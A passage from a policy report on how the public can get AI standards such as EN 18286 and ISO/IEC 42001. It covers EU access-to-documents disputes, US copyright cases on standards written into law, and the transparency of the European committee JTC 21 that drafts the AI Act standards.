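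The legal time limit passed without a reply, which counts as a refusal. On 13 November 2024 the groups asked the General Court to annul an implied refusal, dated 6 September, to supply documents in the format they wanted. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 13 November 2024* (2025) lists the case as T-580/24 and reports the groups' only argument, that the Commission had failed to give reasons. The notice doesn't name the documents, but the dates match the request for the four standards.

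The Commission adopted its written decision on that request five days after the groups went to court. This probably left the judges little to decide, and there is no public sign of a judgment. Even a win for the groups would have established only that the Commission owed them an explanation. It would not have settled whether an institution may release a standard in read-only form.

#### The request for 15 standards

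The Commission gave its reasons in a second dispute. On 31 May 2024 the groups asked for 15 standards on environmental management and greenhouse gases, all European editions of ISO texts. The Commission did not reply in time, so they sent a confirmatory application on 29 July. On 13 November the Commission sent them a link to its own online platform, where they could read the standards after logging in with an EU Login account.

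The groups objected the same day. They asked for PDF or HTML files like those on EUR-Lex, the EU's free database of legislation, or, failing that, the files as the Commission had received them. They also asked the Commission to remove the technical restrictions or hand over the password. They wrote that neither they nor anyone else agreed to the Commission's terms, and argued that the access-to-documents regulation does not allow conditional access.

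In decision C(2025) 899 of 5 February 2025, the European Commission (2025) stood by read-only access. Its first reason was that it had no duty to create a clean version of the files. CEN had sent them with watermarks and password protection, the Commission did not know the password, and the right of access covers only existing documents.

The second reason was copyright. Article 16 of the regulation preserves copyright rules that limit a person's right to "reproduce or exploit released documents". CEN and ISO claimed copyright in the standards, and the Court of Justice had declined in the toy case to decide whether such copyright exists. The Commission concluded that a platform that did not allow downloading or printing struck the right balance between transparency and the owners' rights.

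The groups had also argued that the standards contained environmental information, which EU institutions must make easily accessible in electronic databases. The Commission replied that its platform met this requirement because anyone could read the standards there for free.

The missing password prevents the Commission from unlocking the file but not from forwarding it locked, which was one of the groups' requests. The refusal to do that has to rest on copyright, where the Commission's position is arguable but not secure. Article 16 limits what a reader may do with a document after its release, but it doesn't obviously allow an institution to withhold the file. Another part of the regulation requires institutions to supply documents in an existing format "with full regard to the applicant's preference".

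The Commission reasonably argues that a PDF can reach thousands of people within a day, and that CEN would then have little hope of recovering its sales. But it supported its view partly with the General Court's finding that the toy standards were original enough for copyright, and the Court of Justice has set aside the judgment containing that finding.

The platform also has gaps. One of the 15 standards, which covers environmental labels, was older than the Commission's database, so the Commission held only the cover and foreword in English. It found a full German version and offered that instead.

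#### The request for every standard

In June 2024, the groups made their most ambitious request, for every harmonised standard in force. It was as broad as Schmalenberger's request, which was estimated to cover 8,000 files. The Commission adopted a further decision, C(2025) 1747, in March 2025. Applicants have about two months to challenge such a decision in the General Court, so the deadlines for the February and March decisions passed in the first half of 2025. It is unclear whether the groups challenged either one.

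### One AI standard at three stages

Suppose a researcher in Germany who studies recruitment software wants to know how its providers must handle complaints. The relevant standard is EN 18286, on quality management. The text available to the researcher, and its price, depended on the date.

| Stage of EN 18286 | Free to read | Price of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Draft at public enquiry, from late 2025 | Full draft on some national bodies' websites | €149.80 in Germany for the edition of February 2026 |
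| Published but not cited, 30 July to 13 October 2026 | Full text only in libraries that hold it | €32.24 in Estonia, €149.80 in Germany |
| Cited, since 14 October 2026 | The same libraries, and on screen if the Commission grants a request | Unchanged |

#### The draft

The draft was the easiest version to read for free, through sites such as those of the Greek and Dutch national standards bodies. According to CEN, 31 of its 34 members had an online platform for draft national standards in 2025. Germany's national body, DIN, instead charged at least €149.80 for the draft, which it published in German and English on 20 February 2026 and opened to comments until 20 April. It later charged the same for the finished standard.

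A careful reader could learn a good deal from the free text of CEN-CENELEC's draft, which defined a complaint as a statement that an AI system breaks the applicable rules or causes harm. The definition did not require the person complaining to be a customer, so a complaint could come from a rejected job applicant. The draft also defined quality as compliance with the law and left out customer expectations, which ISO 9001 includes. A recruitment tool that satisfied employers but discriminated against applicants would not meet this definition.

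The researcher could have used these points in a comment on the draft, but not safely in a complaint against a company.

#### The published standard

The final text went on sale on 30 July 2026, and from then on the free draft might be out of date. To check whether the final text kept the draft's definition of a complaint, the researcher had to buy a copy or find a library that held one.

A member of the public could ask the Commission for the standard, but the request was unlikely to succeed while the standard had no legal effect under the AI Act. If a request had been registered on the day of publication, the Commission's answer would have been due by about 10 September, more than a month before the standard was cited.

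#### The cited standard

The citation on 14 October gave the researcher a strong claim to free access, but the shops didn't change their prices. It makes sense to check a national portal first, since that takes only a few minutes, even though CEN-CENELEC's list doesn't mention EN 18286. If the standard isn't there, the researcher can ask the Commission for it, giving its exact number and year so that officials don't need to ask for clarification.

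If the researcher had applied on 14 October and the Commission had kept to its extended deadline, the answer would have come in late November. If the Commission took as long as it did over the 15 environmental standards, the answer would come in late March 2027. The decision on EN 18286 should be quicker, because it is a single document and not a European edition of an ISO text. Both dates are well before December 2027, when the main requirements for recruitment software begin to apply.

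A researcher whose request succeeded would probably receive a link to the Commission's platform. They could then read the clauses on complaints and describe them in a report, but couldn't put the file on a shared drive or give it to an AI model to compare with a company's published policies. Someone with a budget might well prefer to pay €32.24 to skip the wait. A volunteer who needs all ten AI Act standards would find requesting access more attractive, but may have to file ten requests as the Commission cites the standards one by one.

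### Is viewing on screen enough?

The best test of public access is the Court of Justice's requirement in the cigarette case that access be general, effective, free and non-discriminatory. That case concerned mandatory standards, but the Court based access on the rule of law, as it had in the toy case.

Access is currently free, but whether it is effective depends on what the reader needs to do. A person who wants to look up one clause can read it on a screen, take notes and explain the requirement in other words. For this reader the ban on printing is an irritation, and a court could reasonably accept it to protect a copyright that may exist.

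The ban on copying is harder to defend when it applies to people whose job is to check compliance. A lawyer drafting a complaint may need to attach three pages of a standard, and a researcher may want to search all ten standards at once. The portals' terms allow any copying the law permits, but a viewer that blocks all copying blocks lawful extracts too. It could also shut out blind readers if it interferes with screen-reading software, although the access-to-documents regulation expressly mentions Braille and large print.

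The greater weakness is that access isn't general. The portals' published list covers four standards. To get any other, a reader must already know its number, apply, and wait weeks or months. Anyone can read the AI Act itself without applying. CEN and CENELEC say they are committed to "appropriate and legally sound access" to standards that form part of EU law, but keeping most of those standards closed until somebody asks is hard to reconcile with the Court's wording.

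The Commission describes its platform as open to any person, but also as giving "personal access" on the basis of individual requests. This leaves it unclear whether a standard released to one applicant becomes visible to everyone with an EU Login account. If it does, one successful request for EN 18286 would be enough for the whole public, and access would widen with each new request. If every reader has to apply separately, the Commission will have to keep processing requests for a document it has already decided to release.

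Access may also depend on language. The environmental labels standard was free to anyone who could log in, but it was of little use to someone who couldn't read German. The same could happen with AI standards, which affect job applicants in all 27 member states, if the Commission releases only the language versions it holds.

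## How have US courts treated private standards written into law?

US courts have protected people who post privately owned standards that the law relies on, but they have not required anyone to publish those standards. The leading rulings, from 2023 and 2026, rest on fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, so the standards bodies keep their copyright. None of the cases concerned AI, and they matter for AI only where a US law relies on a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which few laws do.

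### When is a standard "reasonably available"?

Incorporation by reference gives an outside document legal force by naming it in a law instead of reprinting it. If a federal regulation requires steel pipe to meet a numbered standard, manufacturers must follow that standard as though the agency had written it out in full.

Federal agencies must normally publish their rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Under a statute quoted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), material "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" counts as published if the Director of the Federal Register approves its incorporation by reference. Part 51 of the Code's first title sets the conditions. The Code's *What publications are eligible?* also requires the material to be usable by the people affected, which depends partly on whether it is complete and easy to handle.

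Neither condition requires the material to be free, so a paywalled standard can qualify. Petitioners asked for a definition of "reasonably available", according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014). The Office instead required more explanation from agencies. When an agency proposes a rule, it must describe how interested people can get the material, or what it did to make the material available, according to the eCFR's *How does an agency request approval?*. For a final rule, the agency must also place a copy on file at the Office, according to the text reprinted by CustomsMobile.

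Part 51 applies only to federal agencies. States and cities, which adopt most building codes, follow their own rules. The first major dispute began in two small Texas towns.

### Veeck: a model code becomes a town's law

Peter Veeck ran a non-commercial website about north Texas. In 1997 he decided to post the building codes of two towns, Anna and Savoy, which had both adopted a model code written by the Southern Building Code Congress International (SBCCI), a non-profit. Veeck had trouble finding the towns' own copies, so he bought the model code on disk for $72. He pasted its text onto his site and labelled it as the law of the two towns, although the licence prohibited copying. SBCCI told him to stop. The trial court ruled for SBCCI, as did a divided panel of three appeal judges.

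In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International, Inc.* (2002), the full Fifth Circuit reversed that result. The judges relied first on Supreme Court cases, going back to 1834, that refuse copyright in the law. They read these cases to mean that citizens are metaphorically the law's authors, whoever drafts it. SBCCI argued that a copy in a public office gave people enough access. The judges disagreed, because citizens may want to reproduce the law to obey it, campaign against it or educate their neighbours.

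The court's alternative ground was the merger doctrine. Copyright protects an author's way of expressing an idea but not the idea itself, and if an idea can be expressed in only one way, the expression loses protection. Engineers could write a building code in many ways, but only one text was the law of Anna. Judge Higginbotham, dissenting with three colleagues, called this reasoning circular because a town that picks one wording out of many has not made the others impossible. He also thought that a town should be free to adopt a licensed code instead of paying to draft its own, and that Congress was better placed than the courts to settle the matter.

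SBCCI warned that it would lose the income it needed to keep writing codes. The majority answered that SBCCI had grown for 60 years without a court giving it this protection, that builders and engineers have their own reasons to want uniform codes, and that SBCCI could sell commentary.

The majority excluded ordinary technical standards from its ruling, writing that the case "does not involve references to extrinsic standards". SBCCI wrote its codes solely so that governments would enact them. The judges contrasted these codes with a private guide to used-car values that New York let insurers use to calculate payouts. The guide's publisher had other reasons to produce it and had not asked the state to rely on it.

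The AI standards would fall on different sides of that distinction. ISO/IEC 42001 resembles the car guide, since companies use it even in countries with no AI law. EN 18286 is closer to SBCCI's code because JTC 21 wrote it to support the AI Act, though legislators have not enacted its text.

### Georgia: who counts as the author?

In 2020 the US Supreme Court took up a related case about Georgia's official code, which contained the state's statutes along with annotations, such as summaries of court decisions. The publisher LexisNexis drafted the annotations under detailed instructions from a commission made up mostly of legislators. The statutes alone were free online, but a printed set of the annotated code cost $412. Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit that later won the toy case in the EU, posted the annotated code, and the commission sued over the annotations.

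In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc.* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for Public.Resource.Org. It held that copyright law does not recognize judges and legislators as authors of anything they produce in their official duties, even if it is not binding. The rule covered the annotations because the commission acted as an arm of the legislature and was legally their author, although LexisNexis did most of the writing.

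The justices based this rule on the principle that "no one can own the law", but they applied it by asking who wrote the text, rather than whether the text has legal force. They said expressly that the rule does not cover private parties without authority to make law. A committee of engineers has no such authority, so the ruling doesn't remove copyright from a private standard.

*Georgia* may even weaken *Veeck*, which relied on SBCCI's text having become law. A defender of *Veeck* could reply that town councillors are lawmakers too, and that the code becomes their work when they enact it. That reply is more convincing for a code adopted whole than for a standard that a regulation merely names.

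### ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org: four fair use factors

Public.Resource.Org had already been in court for years over standards themselves. It had scanned and posted hundreds of them, and in 2013 three American non-profits sued: ASTM International, which covers materials and many other products, the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), and ASHRAE, which covers heating and air conditioning. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc* (2023) notes that the non-profits sold their standards but also ran reading rooms where people could view them.

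The trial court ruled for the standards bodies in 2017 and ordered Public.Resource.Org to stop posting their standards. The D.C. Circuit overturned this ruling in 2018 because it wanted more evidence on fair use, which US judges decide by weighing four factors. In 2022 the trial court found that posting 184 standards was fair use, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc.* (2023).

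The judges considered Public.Resource.Org's use "transformative", although it had not changed a word, because its purpose differed from that of the standards bodies. The standards bodies publish what they consider the best current engineering practice. Public.Resource.Org, in the judges' view, was giving people a free collection of the law. It posted the editions that regulations had incorporated, even after the standards bodies had replaced or withdrawn them.

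**Nature of the work.** Copyright protects fiction more strongly than factual writing. Technical standards are close to the factual end, which favoured Public.Resource.Org.

Copying a whole work usually counts against fair use, but when an agency has given legal effect to an entire standard, a reader needs all of it to know the law. The judges also accepted the copying of background and explanatory passages, because these passages help people interpret their duties.

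The **effect on the market** was the standards bodies' best argument, because a free copy can replace a sale. But Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for 15 years, and the standards bodies could not produce an economic analysis showing harm. ASTM's sales had risen. NFPA's had fallen in recent years, but they also vary with its publication cycle. ASHRAE pointed to no evidence of harm. The court weighed these doubts and the public benefit of free access to the law against the possible loss of sales, and found that this factor favored neither side.

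The sales evidence is weaker than it looks, because ASTM's sales might have risen faster without the free copies, and many of those copies were out of date and so no substitute for the latest edition. But the court had to weigh the evidence before it, not prove that copying was harmless, and the standards bodies had had years to collect more evidence.

The ruling covers only editions that regulations directly incorporate, so it does not protect posting a newer edition that no law names. It also does not decide whether incorporation ends the copyright. The copying was non-commercial, and Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright case* reports that the court said its conclusion might have been different for a for-profit organisation.

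### UpCodes: a company posts the standards

UpCodes, a startup that runs a searchable library of building codes, tested that last limit a few months later. Anyone with a free account can read and copy the codes, and subscribers also get features such as annotation and AI tools. In April 2024 UpCodes posted ten ASTM standards for steel and aluminium without a licence. ASTM sued, but the trial judge refused its request for a preliminary injunction, which would have made UpCodes take the standards down while the case continued.

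The Third Circuit upheld the refusal on 7 April 2026 in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), deliberately following the 2023 ruling. UpCodes shows each standard under the jurisdiction that adopted it and posts only the edition with legal force. The court gave little weight to UpCodes's for-profit status, because subscribers pay for the tools and anyone can read the standards for free.

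#### Chains of references and annexes

The laws in this case referred to the ASTM standards only indirectly. Philadelphia's building code adopts the International Building Code, a private model code that refers to them. ASTM gave no good reason why that extra step should matter, so the judges treated the standards like those a law names directly. They added that UpCodes could not copy every document the model code mentions, because the wording of each reference determines how much of a standard becomes law.

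ASTM also objected that UpCodes had copied passages labeled "non-mandatory" in the standards. The court responded with the example of a standard for steel pipe piles. Under that standard, a pipe's wall may be at most 12.5% thinner than its nominal thickness, so a nominal 10 mm wall must measure at least 8.75 mm. Builders comply by using a table of these minimums, which is in a formally non-mandatory appendix. The judges saw no sense in letting people read the rule without the table. The informative annex on consultation in the draft of EN 18286 plays a similar role.

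#### Evidence of lost sales

ASTM gets about 70% of its revenue from selling standards, but it did not show how much of this comes from standards written into law. It had evidence that some subscribers had looked at the free copies, but not that any had cancelled. Nine of the ten standards were out of date, and sales of the old editions had dropped once ASTM replaced them. The court found the likely harm limited on this evidence, but warned that a serious loss of income could threaten ASTM's ability to write standards. It counted market harm for neither side.

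Posting a current AI standard would be harder to defend. Companies still buy the 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001, so a free copy would compete with the version on sale. Someone who posted it could not argue that demand had already moved to a newer edition.

#### Objections and the state of the case

The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the court confused UpCodes' stated mission with the actual purpose of its use of the standards. The objection has some merit, since an architect may open either ASTM's copy or UpCodes' to answer the same question about steel. But the judges relied on what UpCodes does, such as posting superseded editions because they are still law, and they acknowledged that its audience overlaps with ASTM's.

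The ruling is also preliminary, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), and there is no public sign of a final judgment since. More evidence on subscriptions could change the result. In a separate case brought by NFPA, a California court found that UpCodes uses free content to attract customers and turns some into subscribers, which could make its copying look more commercial.

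The Third Circuit has not extended its approach to everything written about the law. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Third Circuit affirms copyright in Westlaw headnotes and rejects fair use defense* describes a ruling that upheld copyright in headnotes, the short summaries of court decisions in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. Headnotes explain the law but are not part of it, whereas Philadelphia's builders have to follow the steel standards.

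### The Pro Codes Act

Congress could change the rules by passing the Pro Codes Act. The bill would confirm that standards keep their copyright after being incorporated into law if their owners make them publicly available, according to a supporter's statement published by the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026). An earlier version failed in the House of Representatives in July 2024. The vote was 248 to 127 in favor, two votes short of the two-thirds majority that the fast-track procedure required, according to congress.wiki's *Pro Codes Act*.

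Congress has not passed either current version of the Pro Codes Act. The Lobby's *Pro Codes Act* (2025) lists a House bill introduced in June 2025, and PolicySoup's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* lists a Senate bill from March 2026. Both bills went to the judiciary committees and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

Copyright owners disagree about the bill. The Copyright Alliance supports it as protection for standards bodies, but ASME (2026), which represents mechanical engineers and writes standards, testified against it in April. ASME objects that the bill would force private organisations to give their work away. Free viewing could be a real cost for a standards body that now charges for every incorporated standard.

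The bill's effect on posting would be less certain than its supporters suggest. It would undercut the reasoning in *Veeck* that an enacted code is free of copyright. But in the 2023 and 2026 rulings, the courts assumed that a copyright might exist and excused the copying as fair use. Unless Congress also limited fair use, UpCodes could still raise that defence, although a judge might see less public benefit in its copies if ASTM already let everyone read the standards for free.

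### Fair use and a right of access

The EU's toy and cigarette rulings rest on people's need to know the law, so a reader can ask the Commission for a standard and challenge a refusal. The US rulings protect somebody who has obtained a copy and posted it. If nobody has posted the standard, an American reader must buy it or find a place to inspect it, such as the Office of the Federal Register for material in federal rules.

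Once someone posts a standard, though, American readers may be better off than European ones. Public.Resource.Org can offer US standards as files that people can download and search. When it asked the European Commission for European standards, it got a viewer that blocks downloading and printing.

The American system relies on volunteers or companies willing to be sued. The case against Public.Resource.Org lasted ten years. A small charity might reasonably decide not to risk that for a single AI standard, especially as judges decide fair use case by case. A European charity would have even less protection, because EU copyright law lists specific exceptions and has no general fair use defence.

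The two systems also differ on whether the standards body is paid. If a fair use defence succeeds in the US, the standards body gets nothing from the person who copied its text. Under the EU's cigarette ruling, the standards body may be paid, because the EU bears the costs of access.

### Which US laws refer to AI standards?

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closest to giving ISO/IEC 42001 a prominent place in US law. It required companies to take reasonable care when using high-risk systems in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says they could show this with a risk management programme consistent with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). LawFuel describes the programme as mandatory and gives ISO/IEC 42001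 as the alternative to NIST's guide.

Companies therefore had to have the programme, but they could base it on the free NIST document instead of buying ISO/IEC 42001. Following a recognised framework could also support a legal defence.

Those references never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a law that repealed and replaced the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law focuses on transparency and consumer rights and applies from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that it drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences. GLACIS, a compliance vendor, still recommends following the two frameworks but notes that doing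 so is no longer a statutory defence in Colorado.

Other states have kept similar references. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires a risk management policy from those who use AI to control critical infrastructure. The policy must consider NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, so the standard is again an example of how to meet a duty. Under Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also from 2025, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The law doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001, though a company could argue that the standard qualifies.

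Such loose references would be a weak legal basis for posting ISO/IEC 42001 online. The *Veeck* majority held that a work does not become law merely because a statute refers to it, and under the UpCodes ruling, the right to copy a standard depends on the extent of the reference. A Montana power company can comply without reading the ISO/IEC standard, so a court might well decide that the standard's text is not the law. An outsider checking a company that chose ISO/IEC 42001 would still need to read the standard, and would probably have to pay for it.

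NIST's framework causes no such problem, because US copyright law does not protect works of the federal government. Anyone can download it, republish it or ask a chatbot to compare it with a company's policy. But it is general guidance and sets no pass mark for a CV-sorting tool. A rejected job applicant can read its recommendations for free, but may find that they leave the choice of test to the company.

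## Can outsiders see AI standards while they are being drafted?

Outsiders can normally read a draft AI standard only once it reaches public enquiry. Until then, JTC 21's working drafts, agendas and minutes circulate among its participants and a few Commission officials.

Free access to published standards wouldn't let outsiders see how they were drafted. A rejected job applicant with a free copy of the accuracy standard could learn which tests CV-sorting software has to pass, but not who proposed those tests, which stricter ones the committee turned down, or who employed the experts on each side.

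### Who sits on the committee

Most experts reach JTC 21 through a mirror committee, which a national standards body sets up to follow the European work, agree on the country's position and choose people to send. Each national body sets its own terms for joining its committee, including any fee.

Staff time can easily cost a small organisation more than the standards. If an NGO pays a researcher €250 a day for 40 days of committee work a year, it spends €10,000 before travel, almost seven times the estimated €1,498 for German copies of all ten AI Act standards.

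Four European organisations can also take part directly, though without a vote, because the EU's standardisation regulation specifically protects the interests they represent. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission described their work in JTC 21 and gave their average annual EU grants, which cover all their standards work, not just AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
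|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Runs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |

SBS therefore runs the group that wrote EN 18286, which gives it real influence. But small firms also sell AI, so SBS doesn't necessarily want what a rejected job applicant would want.

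Other non-profits have also gained access. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online, attended JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC. Staff from SaferAI attended as members of their national delegations.

EU grants cover most of the four organisations' costs, but the European Commission acknowledges that the organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of standardisation skills. In October 2026, the Commission proposed a reform that would widen participation for smaller firms (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026).

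### Do companies dominate JTC 21?

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that technology companies dominate the committee and write the rules for their own products behind closed doors. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members. Companies and consultancies made up 55% of them and civil society 9%, according to Euronews (2025). The group put academia at 16%, a figure that appears in the answers the European Commission (2025) sent it that January.

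JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness got what looks like the opposite result. It launched a questionnaire for participants in March 2025, and the European Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts.

Both results could be right, depending on whether consultants count as business. Suppose that out of 100 experts, 45 work for companies, 10 are self-employed consultants, and 45 come from universities, public authorities and civil society. The business share is 55% with the consultants included and 45% without them.

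Neither count is easy to check. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, so an outsider has to find the employer some other way. Even then, knowing that an expert works for a consultancy doesn't identify its clients. The questionnaire was voluntary, and respondents classified themselves. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission gave no response rate or separate figure for civil society, and the full results are on the same closed platform.

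The membership also changes, so a count of 143 from the start of that year may be out of date. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen meeting, according to ETUC. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because an expert whose employer pays for full-time work on a standard can draft far more of it than a volunteer who joins one call a month.

The Commission defends a large role for industry by arguing that turning the Act into technical requirements takes people who know how AI products work, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. These are good reasons to have many company experts on the committee, but they don't justify withholding from the public which companies those experts work for.

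### What the confidentiality rules cover

Under CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations, working documents should not leave the bodies that cooperate in their work. Their code of conduct, which the chair presents at the start of each meeting, also bars participants who use information missing from the official minutes from revealing, without consent, who else was at the meeting or whom those people represent.

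An NGO's expert can therefore describe a dispute over accuracy thresholds in general terms, but shouldn't send the draft clause to a journalist or name the company that opposed it. The minutes are also private. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that data protection and copyright prevented JTC 21 from sharing them with the public.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. An engineer may be more willing to admit that their employer's product would fail a proposed test if competitors can't quote the remark. Publishing early drafts can also mislead people. In December 2025 the drafting team was still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk management standard, so a newspaper that reported a clause as a coming rule could easily have been wrong within weeks.

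These reasons justify keeping speakers' names out of the minutes and perhaps delaying the release of drafts. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the list of participating organisations, because that list wouldn't reveal what anyone said.

CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had done more to inform the public about AI than was customary for other standards. JTC 21 has a website and a LinkedIn group, and the inclusiveness newsletter that ETUC coordinates had about 500 subscribers by early 2026. Readers can learn from the newsletter which drafts exist and when they open for comment, but it refers them to their national standards body for details of a draft because the projects are confidential.

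### What a non-member can do at the public enquiry

According to ETUC, anyone from a CEN or CENELEC member country may comment during the public enquiry, including people who have never joined a standards body. Instructions for getting the draft are on the national standards body's website. A researcher in the United States who has tested recruitment software would need a colleague from a member country to submit the comment.

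Comment deadlines vary by country, so commenters have to check their own national body's date. ETUC gave 22 January 2026 as the closing date for the draft of EN 18286 and warned that some national consultations could end sooner, but the German one ran until 20 April.

Public enquiry comes late in the drafting. At the Copenhagen meeting, Commission officials said they would check every standard they had requested before it went to enquiry. By the time an outsider reads the draft, the committee has usually settled its structure and the Commission has had a chance to object. An outsider can therefore use the enquiry to correct a definition, but it is a poor time to argue that providers shouldn't be allowed to choose their own accuracy metrics.

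### The decision to speed up the AI standards

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the key AI standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. According to CEN-CENELEC, the group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments".

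The boards also shortened the last stage. Normally, the committee revises a draft after the public enquiry, and the national members then hold a formal vote on the revised draft. A draft that passes the enquiry can now skip both steps, in which case the committee leaves the comments for the next version.

Suppose the accuracy draft lets a provider report one overall error rate, and a women's rights group asks for separate rates for women and men. The committee could add that requirement before publication under the normal procedure, but under the accelerated one, the first edition could go on sale without it. A company could then rely on that edition once the Commission had cited it, so even an excellent comment might not help people who apply for jobs before the standard is revised.

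CEN and CENELEC maintain that the process stays open. The working groups see each draft before the enquiry, and the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. The boards consulted the four funded organisations before deciding and describe the measures as temporary. Commission officials supported the decision at the Copenhagen meeting and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

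Skipping the second vote can be defended. If the text doesn't change after the enquiry, the national members would only be voting again on a document they have just approved. Delay also harms the public, since the EU postponed the rules for recruitment software partly because the standards were late.

People who comment on drafts lose more, because the committee no longer has to answer their comments before the standard can take legal effect. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about closed-door standard-setting before the small drafting group existed, and the group makes that complaint more pressing. Even JTC 21's working groups now see some of the most important drafts only once these are nearly finished.

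### The Ombudsman's inquiry

#### The complaint

On 12 May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission, under the access-to-documents regulation, for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that SBS runs. It also sent the Commission a legal paper arguing that standard-setting must respect the rule of law, including transparency and the public's right to participate.

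The group complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July, before the Commission had answered the request. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests on the committee. It proposed rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws and policies.

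The Commission refused the request on 28 August because its digital department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no document showing the experts' affiliations. The group could have asked for a review of the refusal but did not.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. The opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. Anjinho put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect several documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. An inspection doesn't make a document public, because the Ombudsman keeps confidential material from the complainant unless the Commission agrees to release it.

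#### The Commission's answer

In January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how CEN and CENELEC produced them. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the James Elliott judgment, in which the Court of Justice relied on the Commission's close monitoring of standardisation.

The European Commission accepted in its reply of 12 February 2026 that it must monitor the work in detail and check the final texts, but maintained that the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies. Seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were.

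The Commission repeated that the platform does not show affiliations. That is a fair answer to a request for documents, since the right of access doesn't oblige an institution to compile new ones. Its answer on agendas and minutes is less convincing. Five officials from the unit that supervises the AI Act, and a few others, can open JTC 21's folders on the platform, so the refusal depends on distinguishing between being able to read a document and holding it.

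The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, so the toy ruling creates no overriding public interest in disclosing them. It concluded that it must refuse access to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Its reading of that ruling is sound, but a different public interest might still justify disclosure, such as letting people see who influences rules on discrimination while there is time to object.

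The commercial argument is also stronger for drafts than for minutes or lists of participants, which nobody sells. Some national bodies sell drafts, so releasing them could cost those bodies money. Minutes may quote draft clauses, but the Commission could black those out. Publishing a list of organisations seems unlikely to reduce sales of a standard.

The Commission rejected applying the expert-group rules to JTC 21 because they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. This would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of their knowledge. That is a reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but it doesn't rule out disclosure, because a rule could require experts to name their employers and clients without excluding anyone. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect of disclosure on CEN and CENELEC's business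 model.

#### The outcome

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied with the level of transparency. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the Court of Justice had ruled only on finished standards, not on whether the public interest could also require disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss which legal instruments the Commission could use to make the standards bodies more open.

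The decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made suggestions that the summary does not list.

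The European Ombudsman announced the result two days later under the title "Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI". The title describes the Ombudsman's suggestions, but the finding went in the Commission's favour. The suggestions don't bind the Commission, which has limited power over CEN and CENELEC, both private organisations.

The Commission's best opportunity may be the next standardisation request, in which it could require CEN and CENELEC to publish a list of participating organisations, though they would be free to decline the request. The current request already requires them to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society.

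The inquiry leaves the legal question about the minutes open, and only a court case over a refused request could settle it.

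## How does paid access affect scrutiny by researchers and civil society?

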